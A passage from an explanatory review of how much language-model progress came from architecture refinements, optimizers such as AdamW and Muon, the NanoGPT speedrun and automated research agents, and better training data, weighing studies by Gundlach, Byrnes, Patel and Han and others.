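The paper also divides innovations unevenly. It splits the later refinements into individual components but counts the Transformer as one innovation, even though the Transformer combined several ideas from different groups. The 352× figure covers that whole combination, and the experiments don't show how much of it came from attention. The LSTM baseline already used AdamW and the 2017 recipe, so the total excludes gains from refinements made between 2012 and 2017. Both choices make progress look more concentrated in a few innovations.

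The team didn't experiment with different datasets. This is a serious gap, because scale dependence can't explain some recent progress. Ho notes that models became more capable in a year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

The paper covers innovations only up to the first half of 2023, and later work may strengthen its main argument. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. The gain is 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20× at 10^20 FLOP in the other, well above the constant 2× that Gundlach and colleagues assume. With 7× in place of 2×, mixture of experts would be a third large innovation, accounting for about a fifth of the logarithmic total.

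### A similar result from a separate study

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues similarly distinguished "compute-dependent" from "compute-independent" advances. They based most of their estimates of the gains on the original publications. The 2017 Transformer, for example, matched or beat earlier translation systems that used 20 to 50 times more compute. They put the gain from mixture of experts at 7–11×, from sparse attention (in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones) at 4.8–7×, and from rotary encoding and layer normalization at about 1.7× each.

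When these figures are multiplied together, the compute-dependent advances account for 86–89% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, very close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the study's co-authors, suggests a higher share of "perhaps ~99%". The match with the 88% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the estimates are rough. For example, the 11× for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip hours used for two models from different companies, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which also differed in their chips and in many other methods.

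Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models with about 50 and 110 million weights. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a 3.5× gain on the smaller model but only 1.8× on the larger one. These methods were supposed to be compute-independent, so the result suggests that even ordinary refinements can lose value with scale. Unlike the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, these three overlapped little, since their separate gains on the smaller model multiply to about 3.65×, close to the combined 3.5×.

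By contrast, two methods that Sanderson and colleagues had classed as compute-dependent had higher gains on the larger model. Sparse attention rose from 0.52× to 0.96×, and multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model is in use, rose from 0.67× to 0.93×. A gain below 1× means the method wastes compute, so neither became useful for training at these sizes. The sparse-attention result is also hard to interpret, because its lowest loss on the larger model was 3.418, clearly better than the baseline's 3.542, which should correspond to a gain above 1×. In any case, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

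### The charge of double counting

Byrnes uses the results of Gundlach and colleagues to estimate that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, core learning methods have improved by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate includes 2–3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the refinements in the ablations, and another 2× for tricks the paper left out. Byrnes treats data, longer contexts and hardware-specific engineering as separate categories, and admits to having no experience training language models.

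As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might explain 6×, better learning methods 5×, engineering 2.5× and better data 8×. These factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to show that the account is plausible and did not measure them.

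Dario Amodei, writing from inside a frontier company, gives a quite different account. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he guesses that improvements of all sizes add up to about 4× a year, compared with the 1.68× estimate his team published in 2020. At the typical sizes he gives, one 2× improvement and four 1.2× improvements would be enough for a year's progress. That progress wouldn't require any of the rare 10× improvements, and small and medium-sized gains could make up much of the total.

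Byrnes finds this hard to believe. A gain of 4× a year for seven years would total about 16,000×, and Byrnes thinks Amodei's description implies at least 3,000× on any reading. Published changes to the Transformer account for far less than that, so Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and communication between them cuts the figure to 40%. If its engineers restore 60%, they have made training 1.5× more efficient, but an outsider would see only more chips running at the same efficiency as before. Anyone who counts the 1.5× as algorithmic progress and also counts all the new chips has counted the same gain twice. The same can happen when engineers adapt a training method to a new chip's faster but less precise arithmetic.

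Figures that a commenter collected on Byrnes's post give this some support. Large training runs used 30% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and about 40% in 2024. Engineers did a great deal of work in those years, but most of it seems to have kept utilization from falling as clusters grew. Amodei's multipliers also can't be compared directly with gains measured in FLOP, because they are based on the dollar cost of reaching a given performance and explicitly include more efficient use of hardware.

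Amodei's defenders can reply that the 4× describes 2025, not the whole period. If the yearly rate was 1.68× until 2020 and then climbed steadily to 4×, the total over seven years would be about 330×, far below 3,000×. Byrnes doubts that progress sped up so much, because the easiest improvements should have come first. Amodei may also be including better data, although his wording suggests otherwise.

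Another reply is that public experiments cover only some of the methods in use. The same commenter lists more than a dozen techniques that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, though some came after the period the paper covers. The commenter also points out that Gopher, a 2021 model, matched two openly documented model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute, and that no published method explains the difference. Byrnes answers that Gopher's training data included far more books. Either way, differences between companies can be as large as several years of measured progress, and much of what the leading companies know may be unpublished.

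Byrnes's examples show that some of Amodei's multipliers probably don't belong in a count of algorithmic gains. Determining how many would require a company's internal records. The public evidence supports the narrower claim that, up to 2023, the published refinements to the Transformer that researchers have tested together produced little gain compared with the Transformer itself.

### Reasoning models

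At least one more large advance has come since then. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to make those steps more effective. OpenAI released its first, o1, in 2024. Amodei classes this change separately from the multipliers, as a shift in the kind of training that companies scale up.

Ho and Berg estimate the gain from reasoning training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to calculate how much compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about 9× as much. Across several models and three science and mathematics tests, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central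 value of about 10×. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the original compute.

Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the new training and half to longer answers. If the total gain were 10×, the training alone would account for about 3×. The longer answers use 10 to 20 times more tokens, so that half of the gain requires extra computation for every question. The gain also varies by subject. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit in personal writing and editing.

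The 10× and 3,360× figures can't be multiplied together, because the 10× refers to test scores and the 3,360× to pretraining loss. The 10× is still much larger than the gain from any single refinement in the ablations. It may also depend on scale. Forethought points out that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, since otherwise there are no successes to reinforce. It also notes that small models stop improving much sooner than large ones. Nobody has yet published a measurement of how the gain from reasoning training changes with compute.

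## How much have better optimizers and other small refinements added?

In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, no single refinement to a very small Transformer cut the compute needed by as much as half. In larger experiments and public logs of small changes, a typical refinement also saves little compute, but dozens together can cut the compute a small model needs by a factor of 30. Some refinements save almost nothing in a small run but are essential in a large one.

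### SGD, momentum and Adam

Every optimizer in common use starts from the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program estimates the gradient g from a batch of examples. SGD then changes each weight w by the rule

w ← w − η·g

where η is the learning rate. This works poorly when the loss is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. A learning rate low enough to avoid overshooting in the steep directions makes progress along the flat ones very slow.

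Momentum, an idea from the 1960s, replaces the gradient with a running sum of past gradients:

m ← β·m + g

w ← w − η·m

The constant β is usually 0.9 or higher. If the gradient g stays about the same from step to step, the sum builds up to about g/(1 − β), which is ten times a single gradient at β = 0.9 and fifty times at β = 0.98. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the terms mostly cancel.

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

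m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The full version also corrects both averages for starting at zero. Since √v is the typical size of a weight's gradient, dividing by it gives all weights steps of roughly similar size. If one weight's gradients are a hundred times larger than another's, SGD moves it a hundred times as far, while Adam moves both about equally. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

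### Why deep networks were hard to train

To compute the gradient, the program works backwards from the loss through every layer, and each layer multiplies the signal by a factor that depends on its weights. Over ten layers, a factor of 0.5 shrinks the signal to about a thousandth of its size, a problem called vanishing gradients, while a factor of 2 grows it about a thousandfold, which is called exploding gradients. Beren Millidge (2026) explains in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* that a network with vanishing gradients effectively learns only a shallow model, however many layers it has.

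In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio traced part of the trouble to networks' random starting weights. For a unit with n inputs, researchers commonly drew each weight from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n. These weights have a variance of 1/(3n), so the sum of the unit's n weighted inputs has about a third of the inputs' variance. Over ten layers, the variance shrinks about 59,000-fold. Glorot and Bengio proposed a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the numbers of units in the layers before and after. This keeps signals roughly the same size as they pass forward and backward through the network, and adds no computation.

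Many researchers still doubted that SGD could train deep networks well. The best results came from Hessian-free optimization, an elaborate method that estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. In 2013 Ilya Sutskever, James Martens, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton tested whether plain momentum could match it. With carefully chosen starting weights and a momentum coefficient β that rose slowly during training, momentum reached results on deep and recurrent networks that only the Hessian-free method had reached before. Momentum couldn't train badly initialized networks, and well-initialized ones did much worse when momentum was missing or badly tuned. The gain can't be divided between these two simple refinements, because each helped little without the other.

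### How far tuning closes the gap between SGD and Adam

Until about 2018 many practitioners preferred SGD with momentum to Adam, because it often gave better accuracy on new data. Transformers seemed to be different, and some researchers reported that SGD couldn't train them as language models at all. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, looked for conditions in which it could. They trained a Transformer with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens, tuned both optimizers, and varied the number of text sequences in each batch. These were the best perplexities (lower is better):

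| Sequences per batch | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

Tuning nearly closes the gap between SGD and Adam for small batches but does little for large ones. Because every run used the same amount of text, a run with batches of 1,024 took a sixteenth as many steps as one with batches of 64. When Srećković and colleagues allowed more steps, SGD caught up with Adam. It also beat Adam on a model with a billion weights, in a five-day run of 850,000 steps with 16 sequences per batch.

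Their explanation is that Adam behaves much like a rule that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. In a small batch, the gradient estimate is so noisy that the sign is often wrong, and many steps cancel out. A larger batch makes the sign more reliable, so average progress per step grows roughly with the square root of the batch size, up to a limit. SGD's average step is the same at any batch size, so a larger batch hardly speeds it up early in training.

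Developers of large models need big batches because they divide each batch among thousands of chips working in parallel. With SGD, most of those chips would add almost nothing. The value of Adam therefore depends heavily on how much parallel hardware a developer has. The 1.67× gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for AdamW applies to one small setup. Millidge writes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that large-scale training became possible only with Adam.

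### Newer optimizers against well-tuned AdamW

SGD and Adam update each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Its momentum matrix M can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ holds the strength of the update in each. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ, so that a few strong directions don't dominate the update. SOAP, another recent optimizer, rotates the gradient into coordinates in which its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, and then applies Adam.

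Most papers that introduced new optimizers claimed they trained models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that many of these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe could make AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights.

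They then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time and keeping every change that clearly lowered the final loss, until no change helped. For the largest models, they predicted good settings from those of the smaller ones. None of the ten was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, measured by the text needed to reach a given loss. At 1.2 billion weights, the speedup from Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1×, and Muon's average score on ten standard tests was no better than AdamW's (66.98 against 67.15). Their fitted trend implied that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

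Rankings also vary between benchmarks. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a separate comparison of eleven methods in which two other new ones, AdEMAMix and MARS, did particularly well in the larger runs. Wen and colleagues think smaller batches and less thorough tuning explain most of the difference.

Later studies suggest that the newer optimizers' advantage faded in larger models partly because of their settings. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady gain of about 1.4× for Muon, SOAP and a related method from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, if the learning rate and weight decay are adjusted correctly for model size. With a cruder rule, Muon's gain fell below 1.1× at the largest size. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight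 decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon with this rule was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. The modified Muon's lead grew in longer runs.

The largest public comparison comes from the chipmaker Nvidia. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models with up to 72 billion weights, of which 8 billion were active for each token. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on the largest model even though its batches were twice the size, which contradicts the earlier prediction that it would fall behind. In other experiments, Muon and SOAP stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. With Muon, the largest model's average test score rose from 59.0 to 63.5 on coding but fell from 84.0 to 80.8 on mathematics. The team used a matching rule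 to carry learning rates over from one optimizer to another, which is less thorough than tuning each optimizer separately.

A better optimizer can also take longer to run. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained language models of 18 and 34 million weights on one chip. Muon did better than AdamW when both were given the same amount of text, but AdamW did 3–7% better when both were given the same amount of time, because updating the weights took up more than half of Muon's training time. This overhead matters less in large runs, where good software can reduce it to under 10%.

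Several Chinese developers have used the Muon optimizer to train GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Muon is the first serious challenger to AdamW in nearly a decade, but careful comparisons put its gain at roughly 1.1–1.4×. On a logarithmic scale, even a lasting 1.4× gain would equal only about 4% of the 3,360× total that Gundlach and colleagues report.

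### Old image networks with new recipes

Optimizers are only one part of a training recipe, and experiments in image recognition have measured the effect of updating the whole recipe. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Irwan Bello and colleagues took a 200-layer ResNet, an architecture from 2015, and added later training techniques one by one. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture raised it to 83.4%. The training techniques therefore accounted for almost three-quarters of the improvement.

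The order of the changes mattered. Training for longer at first lowered accuracy by half a point because the network began to memorize its training images. It helped only after the team had added measures against memorization. Those measures also made strong weight decay unnecessary, so reducing it gave the largest single gain, 1.5 points.

In *ResNet Strikes Back* (2021), Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou raised the accuracy of the smaller ResNet-50 from about 76% to 80.4%, but this took more compute because they trained it for 600 passes through the images, against 90 in the usual recipe. Their recipe that used the least compute is a fairer measure of the efficiency gain. It reached 78.1% with 100 passes on smaller images, which takes less compute than the old recipe.

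### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed record of small refinements to a language model comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small GPT-2-style model. The best time fell from an initial 45 minutes in May 2024 to 77.34 seconds by June 2026, about 35 times faster.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, used an AI coding assistant to sort the 77 speedrun records set up to March 2026 by how original their ideas were. By then the record time was 1.43 minutes, a total gain of 31×, and each record was on average between 4% and 5% faster than the last. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or adapting a known technique, together brought about 21×, which is 89% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. One record gained 30% by using a newly released software library for attention. Another came from upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, the software that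 runs the training. Among its examples, METR counted only Muon, which Jordan first developed for the speedrun, as a breakthrough.

Most of the speedup in the NanoGPT speedrun came early and from existing research. Entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 3 by January 2025, mainly by adding methods that other people had published. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record then stayed near 3 minutes until July before falling to 2 minutes 20 seconds. From January 2025 to June 2026, training became about 1.8× faster per year, and a third of the later records contained new inventions. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a typical late step, in which a small change to attention, made after dozens of failed experiments, allowed a shorter run and cut the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds.

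The speedrun is the best evidence for the view that progress comes from accumulation. Dozens of modest steps produced a gain of more than 30× with the data held fixed, well above Byrnes's estimate of less than 10× for all improvements in core learning methods since 2018. Gundlach calculated that the speedrun's gains, spread evenly over 2019–2026, imply 6.8× for 2019–2023, compared with only 2.85× predicted from the earlier ablations. He suspects some of the difference comes from tricks that suit only this contest, but thinks the ablations probably missed some innovations. The gains look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, so they carry over to somewhat larger models, but nobody has tested the full collection of tweaks at the size of a frontier model.

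### Nanochat and the cost of GPT-2

Nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's model that matches GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the cost, includes many improvements from the speedrun. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, while nanochat took 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and scored slightly higher on a set of 22 tests. The project has a stricter rule than the speedrun, since its guidelines allow only changes that work for networks of different depths.

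Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly splits the 600×, on a logarithmic scale, into 40% from learning methods and engineering together, 33% from better data and 28% from cheaper hardware. The split depends on the hardware estimate, which Byrnes puts at 6×. Gundlach estimates that the price of an operation had already fallen about tenfold by 2024, which would leave only 60× for everything else.

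Gundlach's own calculation is for an earlier replication, in which Karpathy matched GPT-2 on a different test in 2024 for $672. After accounting for the tenfold fall in prices, Gundlach attributes about 3× of the saving to using fewer operations, mainly by training on better text and repeating it less, and about 2.25× to making better use of the chips. The inputs are so uncertain that the last factor could be close to 1. The cost later fell from $672 to $73 in less than two years. Hardware contributed little to that drop, since both runs used H100s, but the two prices are hard to compare because the tests were different.

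### Automated search for tweaks

A machine should be able to find refinements that depend more on many trials than on a rare insight. Karpathy released autoresearch, a program designed to do this, in March 2026. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* describes it as a 630-line script that lets an AI agent change training code, run a five-minute experiment, check the result and try again. METR lists speedups to nanochat among autoresearch's results.

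AI agents have also set records in the speedrun. By March 2026 the official history credited four records to agents working with a human partner. METR considered none of the four ideas deep, but saw no clear difference between them and recent human entries. One agent found that the training software had been ignoring a setting for months, which every human entrant had missed. In June an AI system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post by Yiping Wang on Backlist (2026).

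Even a large search of this kind can find only a small gain. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a test on a separate track of the contest, where entrants try to use as few training steps as possible and may change little except the optimizer and its settings. Two coding agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction.

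A small percentage speedup is worth more when a company's computing budget is huge. Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs by repeatedly changing and testing them, made one operation in Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster. Dubach reports that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

### Refinements that make larger runs possible

Millidge's *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* supports Patel and Han's suggestion that work on models mattered mainly by making larger runs possible. Millidge argues that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever stops a model from improving as it grows, and that lowering loss at a fixed size is secondary. Making a network larger is an easy experiment, but it only helps once the gradients, optimizer, data and software all work at the larger size. Millidge thinks this is why researchers took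 so long to discover that scale works.

One of his examples is QK normalization, a small change to attention. Attention computes a score for how relevant one token is to another by multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key, and adding up the products. It then applies an exponential function to the scores. As models grow, the scores tend to grow too, and the exponential can turn them into numbers too large or too small for the chip to represent. The loss then jumps, and training may fail. Rescaling the queries and keys to a standard size prevents this. The rescaling makes little difference to the loss of a small model, so an ablation at that size would show a gain of about 1×.

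Khona and colleagues ran into a similar problem with SOAP. To save time, the standard version updates its rotated coordinates only every few steps and leaves out the newest gradient. This caused oscillations that subsided on their own in a model with 621 million weights, but training broke down in one with 8 billion. Updating the coordinates at every step, with the newest gradient included, solved the problem.

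Memory is another limit. In its simplest form, attention fills a table with a score for every pair of tokens, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs a table of 10 billion entries. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks and never stores all of it. It can make training up to three times faster in some setups, but Gundlach regards this kind of work as mostly "enabling rather than directly cost-reducing", because it allows models that would otherwise be impractical. Millidge describes grouped-query attention similarly. It lets several queries share the same keys, so a chip reads less data for each new token, and this helped extend the text a model can handle from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands.

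The compute-equivalent gain can't measure such cases well, because if the old method fails above a certain model size, no amount of compute lets it match the new one. Millidge suspects that these limits usually begin as slight inefficiencies and get worse with scale. If so, removing them should produce a gain that grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no such growth for four common refinements, but their largest Transformer had 29 million weights, far fewer than the models in which these failures appear. A proper test would retrain a very large model with one refinement removed at a time, and each trial could take as much compute as the original training run.

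Millidge argues from practical experience and doesn't estimate how much refinements contribute. The argument gives a reason to think that their log shares are too low, but less support for the idea that any particular refinement was irreplaceable, because many of these problems have several solutions. In very deep networks, for example, the signal that passes from layer to layer keeps growing until the later layers have little influence on it. Millidge describes two quite different remedies. One lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, and the other directly controls how much each layer adds.

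## How much came from better data?

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, and the NanoGPT speedrun also keeps its data constant, so neither can measure the contribution of better data. Patel and Han varied both the data and the model, and in their small experiments better data brought a larger gain than changes to the model.

### Why better data looks like better algorithms

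Most estimates of algorithmic progress adjust for how much text a model learned from but not for what the text contained, so gains from better text show up as gains from better methods.

This could explain something that puzzles Anson Ho in Epoch AI's review. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Ho's best guess of a 10× efficiency gain each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but their designs don't look different enough to account for that.

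The way an estimate measures performance affects how much of the improvement in data it captures. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses loss on fixed test sets, such as Wikipedia articles, so better data counts only if it helps a model predict that sort of text. Estimates based on benchmark scores probably capture more of the improvement.

Researchers can't compare datasets by measuring each model's loss on its own training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, points out that easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality. A model trained on repetitive product listings may predict more listings very well but predict other text poorly. Each dataset also has its own irreducible loss, the lowest loss any model could reach on it.

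One solution is to test every model on the same text. OpenAI did this with 13 of its models, using a sample of its own code, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham based their analysis on the results. But a fixed sample favors models trained on similar text. A company that added code to its training data could lower its model's loss on OpenAI's sample without improving the model's other abilities. Benchmarks have a similar bias, and their scores are noisier.

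### Old and new models on old and new text

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on both old and new datasets, with compute held fixed, to see where the gains come from. Millidge expected most of them to come from the data.

Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in architecture, optimizer, initial weights and learning-rate schedule. Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations of recipe and dataset with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP to measure how performance improves with compute.

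Every model used the same tokenizer and context length. At each budget, Patel and Han searched for the best split between model size and amount of text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. To calculate a gain, they took the score of an older recipe or dataset at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer one matched it.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0× gain and better models gave 3.7×, or about 1.5× and 1.2× a year. Data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. The small gain from models fits the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, which also found that changes to the Transformer after its invention saved little compute in small models.

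Patel and Han also found that the two effects were mostly independent. The sum of one number for each recipe and one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. The other 12% came from interactions between recipe and dataset, and from noise.

The compute savings don't combine as neatly as the scores. Moving from the oldest recipe and dataset to the newest pair gained 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, but multiplying the separate gains would give 44×. The savings from better models and better data therefore seem to overlap considerably, so the two-thirds share is only a rough estimate.

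The results also depend on which dataset and recipe are chosen for each year. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources including scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the 2019 dataset. Patel and Han suspect that such material helps little with English multiple-choice questions. The recipe for GPT-NeoX did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, even though it reached a lower loss on a collection of educational web pages.

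### From Reddit links to filtered web crawls

The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted for. The votes served as a quality filter that took little work to apply. Newer datasets consist of pages that software selected from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing ways of choosing training text, provides 240 trillion tokens from this archive. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several of the project's filters to a random sample. The first three rows below show what each filter leaves when used alone:

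| Filter | What it keeps | Text left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated passages | 45% |
| Common words | Pages with at least two uses of words such as "the" and "of" | 50% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters and others like them | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Pages from RefinedWeb that a quality classifier rates highly, without duplicates | 2% |

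The DataComp-LM team trained the quality classifier to tell ordinary web pages from two sets of good examples, which were answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply and a set of instructions with responses. The classifier may work mainly by rejecting bad pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found cases where models trained on filtered web text did better than models trained directly on a classifier's good examples, even when those examples were plentiful.

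The dataset that Patel and Han used for 2025, UltraFineWeb, relies on a classifier trained to predict which text will actually improve a model.

The DataComp-LM team reported a 10× efficiency gain for DCLM-Baseline. But according to Gundlach and colleagues, most older web datasets in the same comparison were within about 3× of one another at budgets of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, which is one reason they credited data with no more than 3×. The 3× and 12× figures can both be right, because the 3× figure describes the spread among typical older datasets, while the 12× figure compares an early dataset with a very recent one. Together they suggest that progress in data was uneven and that a large part of it came when researchers began to select text with trained classifiers.

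### Synthetic data and distillation

Millidge's case that most algorithmic progress is really data progress rests on more than filtering. Qwen3, a 2025 family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but performs far better. Millidge attributes the improvement almost entirely to data. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a larger dataset that included a great deal of synthetic text (text generated by other models) on mathematics, code and the kinds of questions found in benchmarks.

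Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child coached for an exam from birth, and Llama 2 to a child raised in the jungle. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, just as the second child would have better jungle skills, but the tests don't cover either. We can't tell from this comparison how much the better text contributed, because Qwen3 also trained on more text, which takes more compute. Millidge says the argument is based on experience in the field, not detailed evidence.

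Synthetic text is now common even in public datasets. In Nemotron-CC, one of the datasets in the Apple study, a language model produced 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens by rephrasing web pages. It rewrote the best pages in five styles.

Distillation uses another model more directly, by training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, the teacher. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but not the compute needed to reach it the first time.

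For this reason, distillation may explain more about the cost of using models than about progress at the frontier. Byrnes proposes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen about 3× a year. Ho also notes that some estimates of training efficiency still show very fast progress despite attempts to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data or text written by paid experts, so their 12× figure includes neither.

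### Do large models gain as much?

Patel and Han's largest runs used about a fifty-millionth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Mohri and colleagues give for frontier pretraining. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection matters less for large models. Junk text takes up capacity that a small model needs for useful text, but a large model can absorb the junk and still learn from the rest.

The Apple study supports this. Its researchers trained models on the 3%, 10% or 30% of a dataset ranked most useful, or on all of it. Keeping only 3% worked best at 10^20 FLOP, but by their fitted trend, keeping about 30% would work best at 10^23.

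Mohri and colleagues asked whether filtering would eventually become harmful. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. They then trained models of up to a billion weights on the sample and on each version, going through the text many times, and compared the models' loss on the same three collections of text. For models with at least 330 million weights, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions. Larger models even benefited from added pages whose words were in random order, perhaps because the pages still showed which words occur together.

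Filters are still useful today. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples and projected that training on all 240 trillion tokens would not beat a standard filter until about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times their figure for current frontier runs. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is scarce.

Small experiments can also underestimate the value of new datasets, because they barely test the benefit of more text. At 20 tokens per weight, a 10^19 FLOP run needs only about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText is large enough. A 10^23 FLOP run needs nearly 600 billion and would have to go through OpenWebText more than 60 times. Earlier research cited by Mohri and colleagues found diminishing returns after about four passes. The 12× gain therefore mostly reflects better selection of text, while large models may benefit more from the growth in the amount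 of text.

### Text that resembles the tests

The gain from better data also depends on the benchmark. The Apple researchers built a dataset by selecting web pages that resembled the practice questions of ten standard benchmarks. Compared with unfiltered text, this dataset cut the compute needed to reach a given average score by 4.7×. The reduction was 10.4× on a test of school science but only 1.8× on a test of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents.

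The same dataset beat DCLM-Baseline on the ten benchmarks it targeted, 66.5 to 64.8, but did worse on 39 others, 44.2 to 46.3. When the researchers instead selected pages that resembled the 39 benchmarks, the model scored 65.0 on the original ten, about the same as DCLM-Baseline. So selecting for a wide range of tasks seems to improve models generally, but part of the gain from a narrow selection disappears when the tests change.

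The designers of ordinary filters don't target benchmarks so openly, but they often keep whichever version scores best on them. Patel and Han used ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and they expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different figures. Their 12× figure is good evidence that data mattered a great deal for this kind of test, but much weaker evidence of how much data contributed to AI progress in general.

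They also caution against concluding that work on models mattered little, since much of it made larger training runs possible.

### Insight, increment or earlier compute?

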